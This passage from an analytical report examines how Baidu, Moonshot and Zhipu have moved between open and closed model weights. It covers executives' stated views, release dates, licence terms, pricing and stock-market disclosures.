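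Baidu's position in the market gave Li another motive. Ernie Bot had 13 million monthly users in January 2025, compared with 33.7 million for DeepSeek and 78.6 million for ByteDance's Doubao, according to figures Reuters cited. *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) relays a report in The Information that Apple had struggled to make Baidu's model work on iPhones and was looking at Alibaba's instead. Baidu's revenue for the last quarter of 2024 was down 1%. Baidu had an obvious interest in attracting more users, and DeepSeek had just shown that openness could do that. Both explanations are probably true, since what Li had learned about openness in general was especially useful to Baidu.

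### "Real-world problems at scale"

On the February call, Li qualified his new position by saying that foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) become valuable only when they "can effectively address real-world problems at scale", whether they are open or closed.

Li had been saying for years that applications matter more than models. Sun (2024), in *Gap Between AI Development in China and that in the U.S*, reports that in late 2023 Li called China's more than 200 large models a waste of resources and wanted the effort to go into applications. In Shanghai he said that a model without applications was worthless, whether open or closed. At a Baidu developer conference in April 2025, he repeated the point and criticised DeepSeek for its errors and its inability to handle images, sound or video. Campbell (2026), in *Baidu's Robin Li on China's Push to Diffuse AI Throughout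 Society*, found that Li still put applications above chips and models a year later.

Li's emphasis on applications is the most consistent part of his thinking, and it is compatible with either open or closed models. Like Alibaba, Baidu gains when more people build on its models but has applications of its own to protect. The emphasis is also in tension with Li's 2024 claim that closed models were the only way to pay for research, because a company that earned most of its money from applications wouldn't need to earn it from the model.

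Baidu's accounts suggest that applications do not yet bring in most of its AI revenue. Yang Liang (杨, 2026), in *百度Q3财报*, reports AI revenue of 13.2 billion yuan for the third quarter of 2026. AI cloud infrastructure brought in 8.2 billion of that, about three times the 2.6 billion from Baidu's own AI applications. Many cloud customers are presumably running applications of their own, so Li could still be right that the value comes from applications.

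Readers therefore can't use the qualification to predict which models Baidu will release. That depends on whether publishing the weights helps a model solve more problems for more people. Li thought it didn't in 2024, when he considered open models too inefficient for business, but he changed his mind in 2025.

### ERNIE 5.0 and the models of November 2026

| Announced | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
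| March 2025 | ERNIE 4.5 | Open since 30 June 2025, Apache 2.0 |
| March 2025 | X1 | Left out of the June 2025 release |
| By February 2026 | ERNIE 5.0 | Closed |
| 5 November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base | Open, on separate terms |
| 11 November 2026 | ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview | Open since 24 November, Apache 2.0 |
| 12 November 2026 | Two models for search and video | Offered through an API |

Baidu kept its next flagship, ERNIE 5.0, closed. DeepLearning.AI's *Baidu’s Multimodal Bids* describes it as a giant proprietary model meant to compete with American models, and contrasts it with a small ERNIE 4.5 model for text and images, whose weights Baidu published.

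Baidu shared its research on ERNIE 5.0. *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (ERNIE Team, 2026) explains at length how the company trained a single model with about a trillion parameters or more to handle text, images, audio and video. The same training run also produces smaller models, and one configuration kept nearly all of the full model's performance with 35.8% of its parameters. Baidu could therefore probably have published a smaller version of ERNIE 5.0 without training it from scratch.

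Li's 2025 argument that openness helps adoption applied equally to ERNIE 5.0, but none of these sources explains why Baidu kept that model closed. Perhaps Baidu thought customers would pay for it, or that ERNIE 4.5 had brought in too few users to justify another open release. Li had said only that opening the best models "can" help, and Baidu's February 2025 announcement had covered only the 4.5 series.

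Nine months after the technical report, Baidu returned to open releases. Yicai (第一财经, 2026), in *百度开源最新基座模型文心5.5 Flash Base*, dates the release of ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base to 5 November. The model has 280 billion parameters and uses 14 billion of them for each token. ChinaTechNews' *In Strategic Reversal, Baidu Open-Sources 280-Billion Parameter ERNIE 5.5 AI Model* (2026) calls this a decisive pivot, but Baidu had already made that pivot in 2025. The article also says Li repeatedly called open-source AI a "wealth trap". That phrase does not appear in the 2024 reports and may be a garbled version of the "intellectual tax".

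On 11 November Baidu began selling access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, a version further trained for coding and office work. TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026) reported that Baidu planned to publish the weights under Apache 2.0, and Leiphone (雷峰网) reported in *低调追赶的文心，一口气打出了快、省、开源三张牌* (2026) that it would do so by 25 November. Baidu released them on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026).

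Whether Baidu has now opened its flagship depends on what counts as a flagship. In an account of the quarterly results, Yang Liang calls Flash Preview Baidu's latest foundation model. But ERNIE 5.0 is several times larger, and developers use "Flash" for models that balance ability against speed and cost, as Leiphone explains. Flash Preview still isn't a minor model, since it came first in two of the eight benchmarks Baidu reported and second in four more. It may have been the best model Baidu had to offer that month.

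In 2024 Li treated the efficiency of shared chips as a reason not to use open models. During a half-price promotion, Baidu charged as little as 0.5 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan per million output tokens for Flash Preview, which a company running its own copy on half-idle chips would struggle to match. That efficiency is also a reason Baidu can afford to publish an open model, since many people who could download it will find it cheaper to pay Baidu. As with DeepSeek and Alibaba, this protects Baidu only if it runs its model more cheaply than its competitors can.

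The November releases may reflect Sun Tianxiang's preferences as much as Li's. Leiphone reports that Sun took charge of Baidu's foundation models in July 2026. He had earlier led MOSS, one of China's first open ChatGPT-style chatbots, and the November releases were the first big test of his leadership.

Li himself has said little about openness since 2025 in the remarks these outlets report. At Baidu's annual conference on 12 November 2026, he promised to keep investing in more advanced foundation models and in models for particular applications, according to Science Net (科学网, 2026), in *百度发布两款应用模型，李彦宏：会持续研发基础大模型*. The article doesn't mention whether Baidu will publish the advanced models. Four days later, his comment on the quarterly results was about cloud revenue and applications.

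### Changing a view and breaking a promise

Five months after Li's September 2024 speech defending closed models, Baidu announced that ERNIE 4.5 would be open. The speech had made such a release seem very unlikely. Li had argued his position in detail and in front of his own staff, yet he abandoned the policy within weeks of a competitor's success. His later praise for openness was no better a guide to Baidu's plans, because ERNIE 5.0 stayed closed. A leader's stated view, for or against openness, is therefore weak evidence of what the company will do. An executive who admires open models today could change course just as quickly if a competitor did extremely well with a closed one.

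Li had made claims about which models were better and what customers needed, and DeepSeek gave him good evidence that some of them were wrong, so it would be unfair to call his change bad faith. Ignoring that evidence to stay consistent would have served Baidu badly. Breaking a promise is different, because a promise is supposed to hold even after the speaker finds a reason to prefer something else.

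That difference does little to reassure a developer choosing a model to build on, though, because Baidu could close the next ERNIE whether Li honestly changes his mind about openness or breaks his word. Baidu's specific promises would have been a better guide for developers. The company twice named a model and a date in advance, and it met both deadlines, the second a day early. By early December 2026, it had reportedly made no such promise about the more advanced models that Li says are coming.

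## Moonshot: from doubts about open models to opening a near-frontier one

Zhou Jingren of Alibaba avoided saying whether a company in first place should publish its model, but Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, had already answered directly in February 2024. He told Zhang Xiaojun of Tencent News, "If I have a leading model today, open-sourcing it is most likely unreasonable" (translated in *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*). In July 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which ranked third in the world on a widely used index.

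### Yang's case against openness in 2024

At the time of the interview, Moonshot kept its models closed and offered them through Kimi, a consumer chatbot. Zhang asked whether a company could build its products on open models instead. Yang said open models were behind closed ones. Zhang suggested that this might be temporary, but Yang said it didn't look that way.

He said that anyone could contribute to open software in the past, but a single developer still controls an open model. Outsiders can propose improvements, but many lack the computing power to show that their ideas work. He expected closed models to end up better because closed companies attract more money and talent. Robin Li made much the same comparison with open software six weeks later.

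Yang thought a company might still publish a model if it had fallen behind, or give away small models to disrupt the market because they were worth nothing to it anyway. In both cases, the developer couldn't sell the models for much.

He had raised another objection a week earlier, in an interview with the Chinese publication Overseas Unicorn, translated in ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision*. He said the image generator Midjourney, a closed service, had grown explosively because its many users helped to improve it. Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, had scattered users, so it could improve only when someone trained a better model. When people run copies of a model elsewhere, its developer doesn't learn from what they do with it. This drawback is at least as great for a strong model as for a weak one, and probably greater, because more people would use the strong one.

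In the same interview, he accepted that the top companies might dominate for about five years, though he expected AGI to become as ordinary as electricity within fifty years. If a small lead brings that much business, a company should be especially reluctant to give it away.

Yang made forecasts and a business judgement, and he hedged the most important of these with "most likely". He did not promise in either interview to keep Kimi closed.

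### Why Moonshot opened K2

Kimi had more than 36 million monthly users in November 2024. DeepSeek released R1 two months later, and *Moonshot AI Joins Big Chinese Open Source Wave* reports that Moonshot then lost much of its standing. On 11 July 2025, Moonshot released Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model, and published its weights. The Wire China's *Who is Moonshot AI* (2025) says the policy changed after DeepSeek's rise. It quotes Tony Peng, who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, saying that K2 helped Moonshot regain momentum. Opening K2 made sense by Yang's 2024 reasoning, because Moonshot was now one of the companies that had fallen behind.

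Justin Wong, a Moonshot engineer, explained the decision in an essay on his personal blog shortly after the release. His first reason was reputation, since K2 would have attracted much less attention as a closed service. His second was that outside developers did work that Moonshot had too few people to do. Within a day of the release, some had adapted K2 to run on Apple computers and made compressed versions of it.

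Wong put more emphasis on a third reason, that publishing the weights forces a company to build a better model. A company that only runs a chatbot can hide its model's weaknesses behind other software, such as hand-built routines for common requests. Once it publishes the weights, outsiders will run the model without those routines and compare the results with the company's claims.

Unlike reputation, the other two reasons don't depend on being behind. A frontier laboratory could also use free engineering, and might learn more from outsiders' tests than a weaker one would. But it could get some of that discipline by giving independent testers API access instead of publishing weights. Wong was also explaining a past release rather than promising another.

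Yang gave another reason in March 2026 at the Zhongguancun Forum, a technology conference in Beijing. According to GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026), he said that open models such as Kimi K2.5 were becoming a standard because hardware makers often use them to prove that their products have improved. A chipmaker can download K2.5 and run it to show how fast its chips are, which it can't do with a closed model. If the chipmaker adjusts its chips and software to run K2.5 well, Moonshot gets cheaper computing without paying for the work.

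This is a better argument for a leading company than the one about reputation, because hardware makers would most want to support the best model. The benefit lasts only if Moonshot keeps publishing, since a chipmaker will move on once the standard model is out of date. The trend Yang described gives Moonshot a reason to continue, but the report of his speech includes no promise to do so.

Moonshot was also getting attention for its research, including praise from Elon Musk for "attention residuals", a method that changes how information passes between the layers of a model. Yang responded to the praise in China Daily's *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. Moonshot later used the method to build K3. Musk had praised a technique, so a company could win this kind of respect by publishing papers while keeping its weights private.

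### The ten days between K3's launch and its weights

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 17 July 2026. In its announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI said that the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience", but consistently beat the other models the company had tested. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked K3 third on its index of overall ability.

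At first people could use K3 only through Moonshot's own products and API. The company promised to publish the full weights by 27 July, and Hugging Face's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page for the coming release, showed a countdown. Moonshot said it needed the time to settle technical details with the companies that would host the model and the volunteers who maintain the open software for running it.

The technical details in the announcement make this reason believable. K3's new design makes it harder for a host to save work by reusing earlier calculations, and Moonshot had written code to solve this problem in vLLM, a widely used open program for running models. K3's answers can also become very unstable if the software around it doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning at each step. A host that made this mistake would have sold a bad version of K3 under Moonshot's name, damaging the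 reputation Wong hoped to gain. The outside tests he welcomed would also have measured the host's errors.

The delay also gave Moonshot ten days as the only seller, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and that the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within three days, so it could hardly take advantage of this period. Ten days is also short compared with the more than three months that Baidu sold ERNIE 4.5 before opening it.

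Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, as promised. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that the company also released a detailed technical report and three of the tools it had used in training.

The shortage of computing power reduced the sales Moonshot stood to lose by releasing K3's weights. If customers want three times as much use of K3 as Moonshot can supply, other hosts can serve the remaining two-thirds without taking sales from Moonshot, and K3 reaches people who would otherwise have chosen a competitor. Once Moonshot has three times as many chips, every customer of another host is one it could have served itself. Moonshot announced the release of the weights before it ran out of capacity, so the shortage can't have prompted the decision, though the company may have expected the shortage.

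### What large hosts owe Moonshot

Moonshot released K2 under an MIT licence with one added condition. Any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Moonshot charged no licence fee, even for products of that size.

K3's licence is much stricter for companies that sell access to models. The software developer Simon Willison quotes both licences on his blog, in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). Under the new one, a company that runs a "Model as a Service" business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. The old threshold was $20 million a month, so the new one is a twelfth as high. It also counts the whole group's revenue, including from other products.

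A start-up with $5 million in annual revenue can host K3 for paying customers without an agreement. A retailer with billions in revenue and a small side business selling access to models has to reach one first. If the retailer only used K3 to answer its own customers' questions, this clause would probably not apply, because the retailer wouldn't be selling access to the model. Alibaba, which was selling access to K3 by August, has revenue far above the limit.

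The licence leaves the terms of these agreements to negotiation. Moonshot could ask for a share of revenue, require a minimum price, or refuse to make an agreement. On the day of the release, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts, listed K3 from seven providers, most of them at Moonshot's price. Their agreements may have discouraged discounts, or K3 may have been expensive to run. Its weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 connected chips.

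These terms reduce the conflict between Moonshot's behaviour and Yang's 2024 view that giving away a leading model was unreasonable. The company gave K3 away to most users but kept some control over its largest potential competitors. Outside developers could still improve the software, and anyone could still check the results. The terms most affect customers who hoped that big cloud companies would compete to offer K3 cheaply.

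Willison credits Moonshot with calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source" in its own materials. Lv reports that the model has a modified MIT licence, but the K3 licence no longer carries that label. A reader relying on it would expect much looser terms than Moonshot offers.

### K3.1 Pro and the models around it

Moonshot has opened a series of models since July 2025, including these:

| Model | Launch | Weights | Licence |
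|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 11 July 2025 | Open at launch | Modified MIT, with a duty to display the name |
| K2 Thinking | Late 2025 | Open | Modified MIT |
| K2.7-Code | 12 June 2026 | Open at launch | Modified MIT |
| Kimi K3 | 17 July 2026 | Open since 27 July | Own licence, with agreements for large hosts |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | Open by 5 November | Own licence, named after the model |

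K3.1 Pro came even closer to the top than K3 had. At launch it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, all at 53 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Willison noted that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had ever scored so well against the frontier.

Moonshot AI again set a deadline, promising in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November, twelve days after launch. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported early on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face, so Moonshot either met the deadline or missed it by hours.

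Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data because it was going to publish the weights and did not want the release to extend what freely available models can do. On the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which was already open.

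By that measure Moonshot achieved its aim, because an attacker could already download something better. DeepSeek's later policy uses similar reasoning and has the same weakness, since both let another company's release determine how much danger is acceptable. K3 had solved only 33.3% of the tasks, so even the reduced version was a far better hacking tool than the Kimi model it replaced.

The change also shows how a company can keep its promise to publish a flagship while publishing a less capable model than it can build. Moonshot trained a version with stronger hacking skills and did not release it. Most users won't miss those skills. But if Moonshot sold the stronger version to selected security companies, it would have a closed flagship in that area, and its statement that it opens its best model would need qualifying. Constantin's report gives no sign that it has done this.

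### The reaction in Washington

K3 brought Moonshot far more attention than K2 had, some of it unwelcome. In July, the White House accused the company of using banned Nvidia chips. The release also unsettled investors and led Washington policymakers to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026).

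Openness also gave American companies a reason to oppose a ban. A week after K3's launch, Nvidia, Microsoft and others published a letter supporting open-weight models, though it didn't mention Moonshot or China. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, points out that the signers had commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Replit, a software company that signed the letter, had tested K3 and found it exceptionally good at design. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban but disputed the letter's claim that open models help defenders more than attackers.

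Fewer American companies would have had a stake in keeping a closed Chinese model available. Moonshot has not stated this as a reason for publishing K3, but it has now seen some of the benefit. It also has more to lose from a ban than a company that sells only in China, because developers abroad are a large part of the audience Wong wanted to reach.

### How much the two releases prove

Among these five companies, Moonshot is the strongest evidence that a company's reasons for openness can still hold when its models are near the frontier. People were queuing to buy K3, and Moonshot published the weights on the date it had promised. Yang's 2024 exception for models that were worth nothing to their developers clearly doesn't cover K3. Alibaba then opened Qwen3.8-Max but kept its next flagship closed, whereas Moonshot also opened the flagship that followed K3.

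The second release is weaker evidence than a new model would be. K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so competitors already had the model Moonshot started from. By publishing the new version, Moonshot gave away three months of improvement. Withholding it would have protected that improvement but annoyed the developers who had just adopted K3.

Moonshot was also still behind when it made both decisions, with K3 trailing two models and K3.1 Pro trailing one. Yang could therefore say that he had followed exactly his 2024 rule of publishing only when someone else was ahead. A company in third place gains a great deal from having the best open model, because it then leads in one category. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot has not yet had to decide whether to publish a model that is better than all others, open or closed.

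Each time Moonshot has promised to publish a model's weights, it has named a single model and a date less than two weeks away. By then it had finished the model and knew how it compared with competitors, so the promise was easy to keep. Developers learned when they could download that model, but not whether they would be able to download the next one. Moonshot calls K3.1 Pro the first model in a new series, but it promised to publish weights only for that model.

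Shareholders may soon put more pressure on the policy, because they will expect revenue to match Moonshot's higher valuation. Kong wrote in October that the company had reportedly completed its last private funding round at a valuation of about $50 billion, and that it planned to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2027. That is about twenty times its valuation of roughly $2.5 billion in early 2024, when Yang gave his interview to Tencent News.

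Moonshot might not need to close its models to bring in more money. It has already gone from asking large users for credit to requiring large hosts to negotiate, and it could lower the revenue threshold again or extend the requirement to other businesses. The weights would stay on Hugging Face, and Yang could still tell researchers and chipmakers that Kimi is open. A listed Moonshot therefore seems more likely to tighten its licences first than to stop publishing altogether, at least while another company has the best model.

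## Zhipu: a listed company that mixes open and closed models

Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, a step Moonshot is still planning. It has therefore had to describe its open models to investors in documents that carry legal liability. The company counts openness among its strengths in those documents, but neither its prospectus summary nor the business review in its 2025 results contains a promise to publish future models.

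### From a university laboratory to paying customers

Zhipu grew out of research by the Knowledge Engineering Group in Tsinghua University's computer science department, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Achieves Major Breakthrough* (2026). University researchers build their reputations by publishing, and Zhipu did the same. In 2022, three years after its founding, it released the weights of GLM-130B, its first model with more than 100 billion parameters.

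Zhipu did not extend its academic habit of open release to every commercial product. It launched its flagship GLM-4 as a closed model in January 2024 and later openly released a much smaller version with 9 billion parameters. In July 2025 it went back to releasing its flagship openly with GLM-4.5, which has 355 billion parameters.

On the day of that launch, Zhang Peng told CNBC that GLM-4.5 needed only eight of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were designed for the Chinese market. Eight chips fit in one server, so a bank or a government department could run the flagship model in its own building. This selling point mattered more to Zhipu than it would have to most of its competitors, because in 2024 the company earned 84.5% of its revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, which it calls on-premises deployment.

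These customers receive a working copy of the model whether or not Zhipu publishes it. Publishing also lets them test the model on their own documents before they sign a contract, and keep using it if they later fall out with Zhipu. Both advantages should make a cautious customer more willing to buy.

But a bank could run GLM-4.5 without paying Zhipu, by installing it in-house or hiring another firm. Zhipu can charge for installing and adapting the model, but not much for the weights once they are free. Openness therefore suits its original business only if customers value the service enough to pay Zhipu for it.

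Open weights also help Zhipu sell abroad. In January 2025 the US government put the company on its Entity List, which restricts Zhipu's access to American technology but does not stop foreigners from downloading its models. A foreign government might hesitate to depend on a supplier under American restrictions, and having its own copy of the model would reduce that dependence. Zhipu's on-premises revenue from Southeast Asia rose from 1.1 million yuan in all of 2024 to 17.9 million in the first half of 2025. That was only a ninth of its total on-premises revenue, and the figures don't show how many of the Southeast Asian customers had first tried an open model.

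Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, has been careful not to claim too much for open releases. At a conference in Beijing two days after the listing, he said that people excited by China's open models might think the country had overtaken the United States, but that the gap might be widening. He pointed out that American companies were keeping most of their models closed. His assessment of the competition suggests that he did not believe Zhipu was giving away a world-leading model. It did not commit Zhipu to anything, and he did not say what the company should do if it had such a model.

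### What Zhipu told people buying its shares

Under Hong Kong law, a company's directors can be personally liable to investors for untrue statements in a prospectus. Lawyers and the sponsoring bank also check the text before publication. If Zhang doesn't mention future releases in an interview, it may be because nobody asked him, but the company chooses what its prospectus covers, so an omission there is more likely to be deliberate.

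The prospectus is therefore better evidence of what Zhipu is willing to be held to, though not necessarily of what it will do. A company may intend to publish its next model but not promise to, because a promise could only cause trouble later.

In the summary of its prospectus, Zhipu lists a "vibrant ecosystem fostered by open-source strategy and agentic agenda" among its strengths. It then sets out three future strategies: strengthening its research, improving its platform for selling access to models, and attracting talented people. Publishing weights could support all three, but Zhipu does not list it as a separate strategy. In effect, this leaves the company free to decide whether to release its next models openly.

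Zhipu reported more than 45 million downloads of its open models and more than 8,000 institutional customers, but these totals are not enough to establish that the downloads led to sales. One engineer can download a model dozens of times, and many of the institutions may have come through Zhipu's sales staff. It is still plausible that open models attract developers whom Zhipu then turns into customers through its tools and services, as Longport, a stock-trading platform, describes the business.

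Among the main risks in the summary, Zhipu warns investors in general terms about competition, protecting its intellectual property and whether its research will ever bring in enough revenue. It doesn't list lost sales from giving models away. Open weights make each of the listed risks harder to manage, because a competitor can study the same model or sell access to it.

Two of the detailed risk factors come closer. Zhipu says it cannot guarantee that other companies will run its models well, the problem Moonshot tried to solve by delaying K3's weights. It also warns that others could misuse its technology and damage its reputation, and that its precautions may not work. This warning covers closed models too, but the risk is more serious for open ones because users can remove the safeguards.

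Neither the summary nor these warnings expressly reserve a right to stop publishing. Zhipu hardly needs one, because it has not promised future releases. A shareholder who bought the stock because of Zhipu's open models would have little basis for complaint if the next flagship were closed.

Zhipu might want that freedom because its gross profit covers only a small part of its research spending. In 2025 it earned a gross profit of 297 million yuan, about 9% of the 3.18 billion it spent on research, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its registered English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

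The listing closed that gap only briefly. Caixin (2026) reports that the listing raised HK$4.17 billion and that Zhipu would spend 70% of it on developing models through 2028. That is about 2.6 billion yuan, or roughly ten months of research at the 2025 rate. By June the company was planning to raise another 15 billion yuan in Shanghai, according to Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026).

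Zhipu has no cloud business like Alibaba's that would gain from free downloads of its models, and it rents much of its computing power from other companies. By Joe Tsai's distinction, it belongs with the companies that only make models and struggle to earn money from them directly.

### Pricing power and the closed models of March 2026

In its annual results, Zhipu described the commercial value of AGI as the "upper bound of intelligence", meaning how capable the best model is, multiplied by the number of tokens people use. Zhipu argued that a company with a more capable model can charge more for each token, and it called advanced intelligence "a scarce resource". This language fits a closed model better than an open one, because publishing the weights makes advanced intelligence less scarce.

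Zhipu's recent prices support part of the argument. In February 2026 it raised the price of its Coding Plan, a subscription for programmers, by 30%. By March its API prices were 83% higher than at the end of 2025, and it still had more demand than it could serve. It did this with GLM-5, a model whose weights were public.

Openness did not prevent the price rise, probably because other hosts were short of chips too. Once chips are plentiful, those hosts could undercut Zhipu on an open model but not on a closed one.

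Higher prices could greatly increase Zhipu's profit margin. Its cloud services, which include its API, had a gross margin of 18.9% in 2025, so providing them cost about 81 yuan for every 100 yuan in sales. If the company charged 83% more for the same service at the same cost, it would receive 183 yuan and keep 102, a margin of about 56%. The real margin will differ, since not every customer pays API prices and costs change. Still, managers who had just raised prices this much would understandably want to protect them.

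In March 2026, Zhipu released some new models without publishing their weights. One was GLM-5-Turbo, built for OpenClaw, a popular program that lets a model carry out tasks for a user. Alibaba was closing its best models in the same weeks, so some observers wondered whether Chinese companies were abandoning openness together.

The business review in Zhipu's results describes GLM-5-Turbo as a technical achievement but doesn't mention that its weights were closed or explain why. The pages on pricing power suggest a commercial reason. OpenClaw users use many tokens, and Zhipu was then promoting a separate subscription for them that gained 400,000 subscribers within 20 days. Keeping the model for its fastest-growing product closed would have been a sensible way to retain those customers. This is an inference from the company's incentives, and Zhipu did not give it as the reason.

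Zhipu's revenue is also shifting towards services that benefit from closed models. On-premises deployment, where Zhipu installs models for customers, fell from 84.5% of revenue in 2024 to 73.7% in 2025, while cloud revenue nearly quadrupled. On-premises deployment still produced about 88% of gross profit, but its margin fell from 66% to 48.8%, which Zhipu attributed to spending more on delivery. Free weights may also have reduced the margin by giving customers an alternative, but the accounts provide no way to measure this effect.

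### Which GLM models Zhipu opened

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GLM-130B | Open |
| January 2024 | GLM-4 | Closed |
| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | Open at launch |
| December 2025 | GLM-4.7 | Open |
| February 2026 | GLM-5 | Open |
| March 2026 | GLM-5-Turbo | Closed |
| April 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Open |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Open, MIT licence |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Held back at launch for two weeks of extra safety evaluation |
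| November 2026 | GLM-5.4 | Open release planned, with no date |

The closed models of March turned out to be exceptions, as Zhipu released GLM-5.1 openly a few weeks later. TechBriefly (2026) calls it a flagship and reports that it scored 58.4 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, ahead of the leading closed models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence that Zhipu does not automatically close a model when it gets ahead in one area its customers care about, though a coding score is a poor measure of overall ability.

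GLM-5.2 followed in June, and Yicai's (第一财经) *智谱GLM-5.2上线并开源* (2026) dates its open release to 17 June. *China's Zhipu AI sparks new 'DeepSeek moment' with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026) reports that it was the first Chinese model to rank in the global top three on a major benchmark. Zhipu again published its best model, which it calls its "latest flagship" in the repository *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*.

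*Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* (Chang, 2026) links a jump in Zhipu's share price to the model's release. Such a jump gives a chief executive a reason to publish the next model too, a reason that the head of a private company doesn't have. But Zhipu was also selling a subscription at a tenth of the price of Anthropic's premium coding plans, just as American companies were charging more. Investors may have been reacting to the subscription sales they expected, with the open weights serving mainly as advertising.

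Zhipu has become slower to publish. It released GLM-4.5's weights at launch, but TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of additional safety evaluation. The extra caution was reasonable because the model was partly an update for cybersecurity work. During the delay, Zhipu could also sell access without competition from other hosts, as Moonshot could during its ten-day delay.

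Zhipu has found a way to earn money when at least one large host sells its model. Yicai's (第一财经) *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) links to an October report that Amazon's Bedrock service had added GLM-5.3 and would share revenue based on use. An MIT licence would not require Amazon to pay, so the payments must depend on a separate agreement or different licence terms. Arrangements like this would make openness more affordable, give Zhipu something closer to the cloud income that Alibaba earns from Qwen, and let it reach American customers without building its own US sales network.

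Zhipu made its latest flagship, GLM-5.4, available first to Coding Plan subscribers, on 23 November. According to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026), Zhipu had not yet published the model's size or benchmark results. The company said it would open the API after a safety evaluation and planned to release the weights "in a responsible way" (translated from the wording Yicai reported).

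This statement about a future release is weak, because Zhipu named the model and said what it intended to do but gave no date or licence. Unlike Moonshot, which set a deadline for K3, Zhipu could wait six months and still say it was acting responsibly. "Responsible" might also mean publishing a version with weaker hacking skills, as Moonshot did with K3.1 Pro.

The API opened on 2 December, nine days after the first release, at the same price as the previous model. IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026) does not mention the weights. Zhipu had delayed the API until the model passed a safety evaluation, so it had presumably passed by then. Zhipu may still need to run more tests before releasing the weights, because the API's filters don't come with them.

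GLM-5.4's design could make publishing it more expensive for Zhipu. It is the company's first flagship to use what it calls a Loop Transformer, which generally means a model that passes information through the same layers several times, so it can do more computation without more weights. Zhipu says GLM-5.4 is as capable as models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If it is much smaller than that, competitors would need less memory to host it and could take customers from Zhipu more easily than they could with K3.

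### Liang's charge that Zhipu's openness is forced

Liang Wenfeng contrasted DeepSeek with Zhipu when speaking to investors in May 2026. According to the transcript published by Huxiu, he said that Zhipu's openness feels forced and that its people don't regard it as their original intention, whereas DeepSeek had intended to be open all along.

This is weak evidence about what Zhang and Tang think. The transcript is unconfirmed, and in it Liang gives his impression of a competitor while asking investors for money. Zhipu's shares were already trading, so it was an obvious company for those investors to compare with DeepSeek. Liang therefore had good reason to make DeepSeek's commitment sound deeper than Zhipu's.

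Zhipu published GLM-130B in 2022, before Liang had founded DeepSeek, so DeepSeek's success cannot have forced it to start releasing models openly. In its prospectus, Zhipu presents the open-source strategy as something that built its following, not as a concession to competitors. Zhipu also had its own reasons to let people try its models first, because its business involves installing them on customers' machines.

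Still, Liang may be partly right about the flagships. Zhipu kept GLM-4 closed in 2024, when it could still hope to sell a leading Chinese model by itself. It opened GLM-4.5 six months after DeepSeek's R1 showed how much attention a strong free model could attract. By the time Liang spoke, Zhipu had also tried closing GLM-5-Turbo. Zhipu's record fits fairly well with that of a company that publishes research models willingly and its best commercial model under pressure.

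If competitive pressure is the main reason Zhipu releases its flagship openly, it will probably close the model once the pressure eases. That doesn't make its openness less durable than DeepSeek's, because Liang controls DeepSeek and could change his mind or decide that restraint no longer helps him reach AGI. The pressure on Zhipu comes from free alternatives offered by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which Zhang doesn't control. While those companies keep offering them, a closed GLM has to be good enough that developers will pay for it instead of using a free model that is nearly as good.

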